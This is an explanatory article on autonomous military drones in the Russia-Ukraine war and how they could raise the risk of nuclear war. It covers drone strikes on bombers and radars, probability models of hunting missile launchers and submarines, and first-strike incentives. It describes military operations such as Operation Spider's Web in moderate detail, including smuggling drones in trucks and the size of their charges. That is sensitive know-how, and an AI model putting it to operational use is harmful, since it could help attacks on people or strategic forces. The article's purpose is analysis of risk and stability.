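# Autonomous drones and the risk of nuclear war

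## What are autonomous drones, and what do they have to do with nuclear weapons?

A drone is an aircraft, vessel, submarine or ground vehicle with no crew on board, steered by software or by a person at a distance. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces flew drones for decades before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but that war made them a mass weapon, and in it software has begun to choose targets in place of people.

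Nine states hold nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of them are building autonomous drones, and Russia is at war with Ukraine, which is also building them. Drones are relevant to nuclear weapons because a nuclear force depends on things that a drone can reach or disturb: bombers parked in the open, radars, communication links, and the judgement of a few people who may have only minutes to decide.

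### Who chooses the target

A person chooses a remotely piloted drone's target and flies the drone all the way to it. The P1-SUN, a small Ukrainian interceptor, is a current example. A photograph in McAuliffe's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) shows a soldier steering one by remote control on 1 September 2026. The weak point of these drones is usually the radio link. Both sides jam radio signals so heavily near the front that a large share of the drones never reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026). Russia responded at first with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Ukraine has relied more on software inside the drone.

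Most of that software only keeps the drone locked on a target for the last seconds of flight, after the pilot has found and marked it. It works even if jamming has by then broken the pilot's link to the drone. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, for example, sells the TFL-1, a module with its own camera that can be fitted to other makers' drones. Prices start at $150, and the firm says the module raises hit rates two to five times. That claim comes from the seller, but Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also estimates a large gain. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes her as writing that such systems often need one or two drones per target rather than eight or nine. Savings of that size are enough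 to explain the demand, even if buyers have no wish to take people out of the decision.

A fully autonomous weapon goes further, because no person picks its specific target. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The American military's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses a very similar definition.

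In the best-documented case so far, on 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. None of them transmitted a radio signal. One missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of these and similar drones and found video cameras and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a hobbyist's minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that listed the kinds of object it should attack. The target in this attack was most likely a propane tank.

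The account comes from Ukrainian officers and specialists, who belong to one side of the war. The newspaper's reporters saw two wrecked drones of this type and photographed the computers inside, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The missing antenna is the strongest evidence, since nobody can steer a drone that has no receiver. Operators had aimed the drone at one particular petrol station, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports. The software chose what to hit when the drone got there, which satisfies the Red Cross definition, but the drone had far less autonomy than one that searches a whole country for targets.

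A drone with last-mile guidance can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own target, and differ only in its software, so an observer on the ground could not tell them apart. Proof of whether a person or the software chose the target usually comes from the wreckage after the strike, and may never be found.

### How autonomous were the drones in Ukraine in 2026?

Ukraine has no legal definition of "autonomous", and its armed forces use "autonomous systems" for anything without a crew, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). The study judged that AI in Ukrainian drones then helped with recognising targets, tracking them and navigating, but did not run the whole mission.

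Eighteen months later the partial kind had spread a great deal. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that its forces were using more than 70 types of system with AI or computer vision. It didn't give the number of hits, so the starting point may have been low. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026) describes a trial in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and strike it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts. The ministry says a human still decides whether to use the technology.

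Full autonomy was rarer, but both sides had tried it. Russia's clearest case before Zaporizhzhia is the V2U, a strike drone. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded it as a fully autonomous weapon. Captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them and carried a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. In combat they selected targets on their own and used visual markings to coordinate as a group. Bondar claims only that Russia has achieved "functional independence at the tactical edge", meaning that specialized programs do limited tasks close to the front.

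The evidence is thinner on the Ukrainian side. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode" that attacked whatever they found. The reported result was "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which human pilots established afterwards by flying other drones over the area. The account rests on Kokhanovskyy's word and that later inspection, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies it with "if confirmed". Ukraine has also been testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

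Autonomous navigation, which is a separate capability from targeting, is also advancing. At the start of December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer Tencore had tested autonomous navigation on a ground vehicle during a combat mission. The headline called it the world's first AI-controlled mission of its kind, but the system being tested was for navigation.

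In 2026 a person still normally chose the target, software increasingly finished the attack, and weapons that chose their own targets were used in combat on an experimental scale. Distance is one reason for caution about letting drones act alone. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) said, for example, that an error by a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could endanger friendly troops or civilians. The expert did not expect human operators to disappear in the short or medium term.

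The richer nuclear powers are working on larger machines. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered production of two types of uncrewed jet that will fly alongside its fighters, and it wants more than 150 by the end of the decade. Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of over 200 drones.

### How nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence is the threat to answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the first strike. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such a strike second-strike capability. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's military forces, which in this context means mainly its nuclear weapons and the systems that command them.

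States protect their second strike by spreading it over different kinds of launcher. Missiles on land sit either in silos, which are hardened but stay in one place, or on trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. Submarines carry missiles out to sea, where the submarines are very hard for an enemy to find. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back if the warning proves false, but they are exposed on the ground. The largest nuclear powers have all three kinds of launcher, while Britain relies on submarines alone. A larger arsenal also helps. If an attacker could destroy 95 of every 100 warheads, a state with 1,500 would have 75 left to retaliate with, and a state with 100 would have five.

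*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines strategic stability as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to launch a nuclear strike first. It explains how counterforce weapons weaken that stability. A state that doubts whether its weapons would survive has a reason to fire them early in a crisis. Its rival can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to strike even earlier. Each side's beliefs about the other's abilities are enough to start this process, even if those beliefs are wrong.

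Some states deal with the problem by planning to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors detect an incoming attack, before anything has landed. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes for this purpose. An attacker then gains little by aiming at the missiles, since they may be gone when its own warheads arrive, but the defender has very little time to decide and depends heavily on its sensors. France does not have a launch-on-warning posture. China and India, which both say they will not use nuclear weapons first, typically keep warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows a launch and leaves more time to discover a mistake.

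Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack and gives and carries out a nuclear order. Satellites and radars detect a launch, officers judge whether the warning is real, a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the order goes to the crews. In France, Russia and the United States, one person can make that decision, while China may require the agreement of a collective body.

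### How a conventional war turns nuclear

Escalation becomes nuclear when someone in a conventional conflict uses a nuclear weapon. Chernavskikh and Palayer use the usual categories of deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. A state that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance, or might strike first because it believes a nuclear attack is imminent. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not realise that it is crossing the other side's threshold. For example, a conventional air raid could happen to damage the enemy's nuclear deterrent. Escalation is accidental when it results from error or unauthorised action, such as a malfunction that makes a warning system show missiles where there are none.

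States have different thresholds for using nuclear weapons, so a raid that falls well short of one government's threshold could come dangerously close to another's. This makes inadvertent escalation hard to guard against. China's declared policy is to use nuclear weapons only in response to nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States reserve the right to use them against some non-nuclear threats too, and since 2024 Russia's doctrine has explicitly included drones among the air attacks that might qualify.

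Autonomous weapons are hard to place in this scheme. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy air-defence radars, and the software selects a radar that watches for nuclear missiles because the two look alike. The commander considers this an accident, but the other government sees a precise strike on its nuclear warning system and may have to decide what it means before anyone has examined the wreckage.

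### Why conventional and nuclear forces are hard to keep apart

That radar might well serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Such sharing of bases, aircraft, missiles, sensors or command links is called entanglement. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, a report for the Arms Control Association, credits the term to James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He attributes the practice to convenience and economy, since one set of warning systems and communication lines is cheaper than two.

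American early-warning satellites are the simplest example. They detect both nuclear and non-nuclear missile attacks, and they can trigger missile defences. In a regional war, an enemy firing conventional missiles at American bases would have an ordinary military reason to disable the satellites, since more of its missiles would then be likely to get through. But the United States would also lose part of its view of nuclear launches. Because the damage would be the same either way, it would have to ask whether the enemy was trying to win the regional battle or preparing a nuclear strike. Klare describes this chain of events for cyberattacks on shared command systems, in which the victim fears for its nuclear forces and launches them before it can lose them. A small drone can reach a ground station or a radar, though not a satellite.

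Nuclear and conventional weapons can also share launchers. Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the United States assigns nuclear-capable stealth bombers to conventional strikes on ships. An enemy may want to destroy a dual-capable bomber, one that can deliver either type of weapon, purely because of the conventional missiles it fires. Ukraine had that reason when its drones hit Russian bombers in Operation Spider's Web in June 2025. Losing a dual-capable bomber also leaves a country with one fewer aircraft for nuclear retaliation.

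### Four routes from drones to nuclear war

Chernavskikh and Palayer write that military AI could increase the risk of nuclear escalation in three areas: nuclear command and control, the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and non-nuclear forces. Non-nuclear drones can increase the risk in two different ways, so there are four routes to escalation in all.

- Drones, and the sensors and software that work with them, could threaten the missiles, submarines and bombers that a state keeps for retaliation, and so give it a reason to fire first.
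- Drones could set off a conventional clash between nuclear-armed states, or widen an existing one, until one side turns to nuclear weapons.
- A drone could carry the nuclear warhead itself, as Russia intends with its underwater drone Poseidon.
- Software that sorts warnings, predicts an enemy's moves or recommends a response, partly from what drones have seen, could mislead or hurry the people who decide on a launch.

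Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier". It argues that they make existing dangers, such as war between great powers, more likely because decisions come faster, people trust machine output too readily, and complicated systems have more accidents.

On the first two routes, the drone carries ordinary explosives and has no connection to any nuclear system. It affects the risk of nuclear war through what it hits, or what the other side believes it was meant to hit. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but those commitments do not cover conventional drones sent to a bomber base. Greater autonomy also does not always mean greater danger. A remotely piloted drone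 that reaches a nuclear bomber base can do more to upset a nuclear balance than a fully autonomous one hunting trucks near the front.

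## Could drones find and destroy the weapons kept for retaliation?

A state can protect its nuclear weapons by hiding them or by hardening them, which means surrounding them with enough concrete and steel to survive a near miss. For most of the nuclear age, the superpowers' large, dispersed arsenals seemed easy to hide and protect, and a disarming first strike seemed impossible, as Keir Lieber and Daryl Press recall in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017).

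Lieber and Press, two American political scientists, argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. They say that accurate weapons make hardening less useful and better sensors make hiding more difficult, so an arsenal that would survive an attack today may not survive one later. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its own arsenal. They wrote five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when few people thought of cheap drones as counterforce weapons.

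Drones bear on whether weapons can stay hidden, but hardly on whether hardened silos can survive an attack. Every rival already knows where the silos are, and a drone's small explosive charge would do little damage to one. Galileo argues in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* that repeated hits with conventional weapons could disable a silo, but is referring to missiles such as the Tomahawk. Silos are therefore an obvious objection to the idea that drones could disarm a nuclear power, and Oliver Guest raises it in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), a research note that is mostly sceptical of the threat. Guest adds that because an enemy knows where silos are, a state that relies on them has a strong reason to launch on warning, and so to risk launching on a false alarm.

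### Hunting mobile missiles

The trucks that carry mobile missiles have little armour, and a modest explosion can disable one. To destroy a whole force of these trucks, an attacker would have to collect images of a huge area, find the trucks in the images, track each one, and hit them all at nearly the same moment.

Satellites collect most of the data. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) gives the example of Planet, an American company whose 21 SkySat satellites could photograph a given place about six times a day, in enough detail to show objects half a metre across. Planet planned to raise that to as many as 30 times a day. Human analysts could not look through so many pictures of a large country, so the second step needs software that recognises a launcher, or the tracks and support vehicles around it.

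Keeping track of the truck is harder, because it can move between pictures. At 50 km/h it could travel 200 km in the four hours between SkySat pictures, so it might be anywhere in a circle of about 125,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of England. With 30 pictures a day, the gap shrinks to 48 minutes and the circle to about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would rule out much of either area, but even the smaller circle is far too large to destroy with conventional weapons.

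A drone could close that gap by staying near the launcher and following it. Fetter and Sankaran write that autonomous vehicles with their own sensors and recognition software, guided by fresh satellite data, could in principle identify, track and target missile launchers. Autonomy matters because a drone deep inside a hostile country may have no reliable link to an operator. If the drone also carries explosives, the attacker does not have to send a missile to a place the launcher may already have left.

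Guest asks whether an attacker that found the launchers could also destroy them, especially if it had to destroy them all at once so that none could fire back. This is a serious problem because drones are slow. At 200 km/h, a propeller drone needs five hours to fly 1,000 km, and a defender that notices the attack can use that time to scatter its launchers or fire their missiles. An attacker could shorten the flight by smuggling drones close to their targets, as Ukraine did before it struck Russian bombers in 2025, but those bombers were parked at known airfields. Software can now handle much of the final stage of an attack, but a hunt for mobile missiles would depend mainly on the search that comes first. Nobody has publicly shown drones finding and following a dispersed missile force. In the Ukrainian defence ministry's trial of AI-guided drones, each drone flew only two kilometres before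 it locked on to its target.

The defender can interfere at every step. It can keep launchers in tunnels or sheds, move them under cloud or at night, and jam the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. It can also build decoys. If ten real launchers are mixed with thirty convincing decoys, an attacker that cannot tell them apart and has enough weapons for twenty targets will aim at only about five of the real ones. Cheap drones weaken this defence, since an attacker that cannot afford forty cruise missiles might well afford forty drones. But a drone with the range and sensors to search a country's interior costs far more than the drones used against trucks near the front in Ukraine, so the saving is smaller than the prices of those drones suggest.

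Fetter and Sankaran expect the same technology to also help the defender with deception, communication, attack warning and navigation. A state could, for example, replace a few large warning satellites with many small ones, which would be much harder to destroy. It could also use drones to look for intruders around its missile bases or to imitate a launcher's radio signals.

### How many launchers would survive?

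The attacker's difficulty grows quickly with the number of targets. Let q be the probability that an attack destroys any one launcher, and N the number of launchers. If the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others, the attack destroys all of them with probability q multiplied by itself N times, or q^N. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − q^N.

Even an attack with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would leave at least one of ten launchers intact about 40% of the time. Against 60 launchers, it would leave at least one intact about 95% of the time, and three on average.

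| Chance of destroying each launcher | At least one of 10 survives | At least one of 60 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 98% | more than 99.9% |
| 95% | 40% | 95% |
| 99% | 10% | 45% |

Even 95% is hard to achieve, because an attack has several steps and every one must succeed. If finding, recognising, following and hitting a launcher each worked 90% of the time, the attack would succeed about 66% of the time. At least one of ten launchers would then almost always survive. To reach 95% overall, each of the four steps would have to work nearly 99% of the time, even with an enemy trying to disrupt them.

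The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Launchers share communication networks, operating routines and sometimes bases, so one discovery can expose many of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has secretly broken into the network that directs the launchers. If it has, it destroys each launcher with a probability of 99.9%, and if it has not, with a probability of 90.1%. The average probability of destroying a launcher is still 95%, but the chance that at least one of 60 survives falls from 95% to about 53%. In the extreme case, where the launchers all survive or are all destroyed together, the chance that any survive is only 5%, however many there are.

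Shared faults can also ruin the attack. Drones running the same recognition software would tend to mistake the same decoy for a real launcher, and one new jamming method could stop them all. This makes the attack more likely either to destroy everything or to leave a large force intact. A leader considering it would have to trust software that had never been tested against the real defences. The defender's launchers can share faults too, which is a reason to keep several kinds, since a single failure is unlikely to expose submarines, silos and trucks alike.

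### Searching the sea

Submarines are a harder target. Satellites can see them in port or on the surface, where a drone could attack them much as it would a parked bomber. Since Finland joined NATO, Russia's northern submarine bases have been within 200 km of the alliance's territory. But the missile submarines that matter most for retaliation are those already at sea, and a state that fears war can send out more.

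Light and radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so the main way to find a submerged submarine is to listen for it. This is called passive sonar. Underwater drones could carry the listening equipment, and software could separate the sound of a submarine from the noise of waves, animals and ships. Search theory offers a simple estimate of how well this would work. A drone that can detect a submarine at distance r sweeps a strip 2r wide. If n drones travel at speed v for time t, together they sweep an area of 2rvnt. Where A is the area in which the submarine might be, the chance of finding it is

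P = 1 − exp(−2rvnt/A).

The formula uses an exponential because the submarine may move into water that the drones have already searched. The chance of finding it therefore rises more and more slowly and never reaches 100%.

A fleet of 100 drones moving at 10 km/h, each able to detect a submarine 2 km away, would sweep 96,000 square kilometres in a day. If the search area were 1,000,000 square kilometres, that would cover 9.6% of it and give the fleet about a 9% chance of finding a given submarine. Reaching a 95% chance would take the fleet 31 days, or would take more than 3,000 drones a single day. If five submarines were hiding in the area, the chance that the 100 drones would find all five in a day would be about six in a million.

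These assumptions are fair to the attacker. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study that estimated how far away American sonar could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. A sonar array towed behind a ship could hear a slow submarine from between 1 and 6 km away, and a drone has room for less equipment than a ship. Another Chinese study estimated that a large underwater drone with an improved power supply could travel about 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h. That is roughly twelve days of movement, less than half the length of a 31-day search.

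Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, did a similar calculation for crewed attack submarines, which have much better sonar. Ten American submarines hunt five Russian or Chinese ones across 3 million square kilometres. The calculation assumes that the American crews can detect targets within 10 km, have no false alarms and know which part of the sea each target is in. Even so, they would need about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding a given submarine. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10%.

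Real searches also produce false alarms. Sonar software has to decide, thousands or millions of times an hour, whether a faint sound is a submarine or only noise. Making it more sensitive means it misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. Better algorithms improve this trade-off but cannot remove it. Stefanick reports that neural networks have done well on some sonar tasks, particularly when engineers combine them with knowledge of how sound moves through the ocean, but that they still get worse as the signal fades into the background. Submarines have meanwhile become so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

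An attacker could try to avoid the search by following each submarine from the moment it left port. The United States did this to Soviet submarines in the Cold War, using quieter attack submarines. A drone would have to be as fast as the submarine, nearly silent, and able to keep going for weeks. No current drone can do all of that, so the attacker would need a relay, with a fresh drone waiting wherever the previous one ran low on power. Stefanick calculates that following American submarines this way would take about 100,000 drones at sea, and many more in transit or repair. This assumes that a drone can call a replacement from 10 km away, so the attacker needs one drone every 10 km across 10 million square kilometres of ocean. Longer-lasting batteries would not reduce the number much, because it depends on how far a drone can send a message underwater. A signal loud enough to carry 10 km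 would probably also alert the submarine.

Other sensors do not seem much better. A submarine distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but ordinary instruments can detect this only from about a kilometre away. Some researchers claim that new quantum sensors can detect it from 6 km. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a submarine moving fast near the surface, but missile submarines on patrol stay slow and deep. Lasers can penetrate a short way into the water but cannot get through clouds, which cover the Taiwan Strait between half and nearly 80% of the time. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the technologies in this debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would make detection easier, and then only gradually. Sanchez considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

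Such long forecasts deserve some caution because AI has advanced so quickly. But the limits in these calculations come mostly from the size of the ocean, the physics of sound and the energy a small vehicle can store. Better software could increase the detection range. If the range in the example doubled to 4 km, the chance of finding a given submarine in a day would rise from 9% to about 17%, which is still far too low to find a whole fleet.

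### Why underwater drones help the defender more

The United States hides its missile submarines in the open Atlantic and Pacific. Russia and China keep theirs mostly in bastions, areas of sea close to home that their own ships, aircraft and sensors protect. While an intruder searches a bastion for a submarine, the defender is searching for the intruder. If the defender's sensors tend to find intruders three times as fast as an intruder finds the submarine, the defender will find the intruder first three times out of four. It can improve those odds by adding sensors.

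Underwater drones are well suited to protecting submarines near home, where they can recharge often, use known routes, send data ashore by cable and don't need to be quiet. They can check a submarine's hull for tracking devices and its route out of port for mines. If an enemy is already following the submarine, the submarine's captain can lead the pursuer past a line of sensors. Drones can also act as decoys. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises the Surrogat-V, an underwater drone with a range of 1,400 km that can imitate a submarine and leave a false trail. It is not known whether it works as advertised, but a basic decoy needs little more than a loudspeaker and a recording.

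*China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, that China is building across the western Pacific to make it harder for American and allied submarines to hide. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, called China's wider undersea expansion arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. In Stefanick's terms, such a network would mainly protect China's own missile submarines, since it would expose the American attack submarines that hunt them. American missile submarines can avoid the network and have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in.

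Drones look most useful to an attacker for laying mines outside a submarine base and gathering intelligence about its defences. Stefanick considers both more plausible than long pursuits at sea. Mines could sink or trap submarines that had not left port, but would not affect those already on patrol.

### Large arsenals and small ones

Whether a few surviving launchers would deter an attack depends on how much damage they could do. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, estimates that tens or low hundreds of warheads could do society-destroying damage. A state with well over a thousand warheads could therefore lose nearly all of them and still maintain mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Glaser's article introduces studies on whether satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and other new technologies will change this. Overall,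 the studies suggest that America's prospects of limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation are "poor and declining".

Lieber and Press agree with Glaser that sensors are getting better, but they disagree about what happens when the defender responds. Glaser, quoted in the essay *Variable MADness*, holds that a modest investment in retaliatory forces can readily offset a very large investment in offensive ones. The evidence on submarines supports Glaser. A decoy costs less than the search it prolongs, and the defender can add sensors close to home more easily than the attacker can send them across an ocean. It is less clear whether mobile missiles can survive, because satellites and drones can watch land far better than the deep sea, and much about how the missiles are hunted and defended is secret. Lieber and Press are right that survival is not automatic. A government has to keep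 paying to protect its weapons and notice in time when an old hiding place stops working.

Protecting these weapons is harder for a poor state with few of them. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure, but says the smaller, less varied forces of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable. Its judgement about large arsenals rests on Glaser's article, so it is not independent support for that article. The greater vulnerability of small forces follows from arithmetic, since an attack that would almost certainly fail to destroy all of 60 launchers has a fair chance of destroying all of ten. A small country also has less room to move its launchers and can afford fewer decoys. Guest says that Lieber and Press's argument about drones and image recognition concerned an American attack on North Korea, and recalls them as thinking that other nuclear powers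 would be much harder to disarm.

How well weapons are hidden matters more than how many there are. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten missile trucks, it has a 60% chance of destroying them all. If it has a 9% chance of finding a single submarine in a day, the submarine is at least 91% likely to survive that day. Britain can therefore rely on a handful of submarines, while a state with several times as many trucks might be in danger.

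China is between the two groups. It has enough money, territory and technology to protect its forces, but it long kept a far smaller arsenal than Russia or the United States. SIPRI thinks China's current build-up is probably due in part to worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which will become increasingly autonomous. The arithmetic gives China a good reason to build more launchers, but each one adds a target, and other states may respond with more weapons of their own.

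### Why fear can be dangerous even when the threat is weak

Even a mistaken belief in what drones can do could push two rivals towards striking first. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, analysed this kind of pressure in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

A simple version of the argument runs as follows. A government believes, with probability p, that its rival is about to strike. If the government strikes first, it suffers a loss L1, which is the damage from whatever retaliation its rival can still manage. If it waits and the rival does strike, it suffers a larger loss, L2. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. The expected loss from waiting is therefore p × L2, and striking first looks better when

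p > L1/L2.

When both sides have large forces that would survive an attack, striking first reduces a country's losses very little. If L1 is 90 and L2 is 100, a government would have to be more than 90% sure of an imminent attack before striking first became the better choice. Suppose its generals say that drones can find and destroy most of the rival's launchers. If L1 falls to 30, the threshold falls to 30%. The rival can work this out too and has more reason to expect an attack, so its own p rises. Seeing that, the first government has more reason to worry.

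L1 here is the loss the government expects, and that expectation can be wrong. If the drones work much less well than the generals promised, the government will have launched its attack on a false estimate and will face terrible retaliation. Guest therefore warns that research which exaggerates the vulnerability of nuclear weapons could do harm. The risk of such a mistake also makes Stefanick's and Sanchez's findings less reassuring, because a leader in a crisis may hear a more alarming estimate from an intelligence agency or a weapons maker.

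The formula also shows which government would be more tempted to strike first. If American drones threatened North Korea's missiles, they would first lower the American threshold. North Korea's threshold would hardly change, because the United States could destroy North Korea in retaliation whoever struck first, so L1 would be almost as large as L2. North Korea would need another reason to fire early, such as a hope that a few nuclear explosions would stop the attack, or near certainty that it was about to lose its weapons anyway. Two rivals with small arsenals and capable drones would be in a worse position, because both thresholds would fall together. India and Pakistan are the most likely pair, and because they are neighbours, their drones would not have far to fly.

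Using conventional explosives may lower the threshold further. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on new technologies and strategic stability says only that swarms and AI-enabled surveillance pose "some additional risk" to mobile missiles and submarines. But it points out that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the attack had destroyed part of the victim's nuclear force. An attacker who expects this would estimate L1 to be lower still, and might be badly mistaken.

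Some evidence supports a less bleak view. Guest notes that the United States was reportedly able to follow Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War, and no nuclear strike resulted. One American admiral later recalled knowing exactly where they were, in port or at sea, and feeling able to do "something quite serious" to them at short notice. This case is reassuring but not conclusive, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land. Losing its submarines would not have disarmed it, and L1 stayed very high. The formula also omits much that may hold a leader back, including moral revulsion, doubt about the intelligence and hope that the crisis will pass. Scholars still disagree about how much of the long absence of nuclear war is due to deterrence and how much to such restraints.

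A government that fears for its weapons has alternatives to striking first. It can build more launchers or move existing ones out of their bases. Dispersal makes launchers harder to destroy, but a state would also disperse them before attacking, and an enemy with a drone overhead would see the trucks leave. The government can also let field commanders fire without an order from the capital, in case it loses contact with them, or it can adopt launch on warning. Both policies make a disarming attack less likely to succeed, but they also make it easier for a mistaken officer or a faulty sensor to start a nuclear war, even if the drones could never have found the missiles.

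## What has happened when drones were used against nuclear-armed states?

Ukraine has used drones against Russia's bombers and warning radars, India and Pakistan have used them against each other, and Iran and its allies have used them against Israel. Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power with drones, and none of these attacks led to the use of a nuclear weapon. How reassuring that is depends on what the drones hit and how much the defender needed it.

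### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, 117 small quadcopters took off from trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked bombers standing in the open. The Security Service of Ukraine had prepared the operation for more than eighteen months, and its chief, Vasyl Maliuk, described the work in *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*. Ukrainian agents opened a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, near the local office of the FSB, Russia's security service. They bought five trucks and hired drivers, who carried ordinary cargo so that the company looked real. The drones travelled in small cabins with solar panels and batteries that could keep them charged in a Siberian winter. The agents had left the country by the time the drivers set out for the airfields.

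According to Vialko's *Operation Spiderweb*, each drone carried two explosive charges weighing 1.6 kg in total, and the drones mainly aimed at fuel tanks and missile bays. Charges that small can seriously damage a parked bomber, which has a thin skin and may be full of fuel. Fabian Hoffmann's *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* notes that some of the aircraft had fuel on board when the drones hit them, probably because Russia meant to use them within a day.

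The drones reached four bases: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the Arctic north, and Ivanovo and Dyagilevo in central Russia. Two are more than 1,600 km from Ukraine. Some reports suggest that the truck bound for a fifth base, Ukrainka, near the Chinese border, caught fire on the way. This may explain why only 117 drones flew of the 150 that Maliuk says were delivered to Russia.

Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, explains why so many bombers were parked close together without shelter. Only about a quarter of Russia's hundred or so military airfields have the 3,000-metre runway that a heavy bomber needs, and only four could house the bombers permanently. Ukraine had already struck Engels, one of the main bases, several times, so the air force moved some aircraft to Belaya and Olenya. Russian commanders had talked about building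 shelters since 2022 but had built none. Starchak thinks one reason is that planners still assumed fear of nuclear retaliation would stop anyone from attacking part of the nuclear force.

### How many aircraft, and who steered the drones?

Ukraine first said it had hit 41 aircraft. A year later, the Security Service's anniversary statement, *June 1, 2025*, said 41 had been destroyed. Other counts are much lower. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* used satellite images and video to identify at least 14 damaged or destroyed aircraft at three of the bases. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) attributed the lower estimate to two American officials, and StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia's Strategic Bombers* attributed the 10% figure to a German general.

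| Who counted | Aircraft hit | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine, at first | 41 | most of them |
| Ukrainian government sources, in CSIS | 41 | at least 13 |
| Analysts at Jane's, a defence publisher, in Hoffmann | at least 22 destroyed or badly damaged | no separate figure |
| American officials, in Reuters | up to 20 | around 10 |
| German general, in StratNews Global | more than a dozen | no separate figure |

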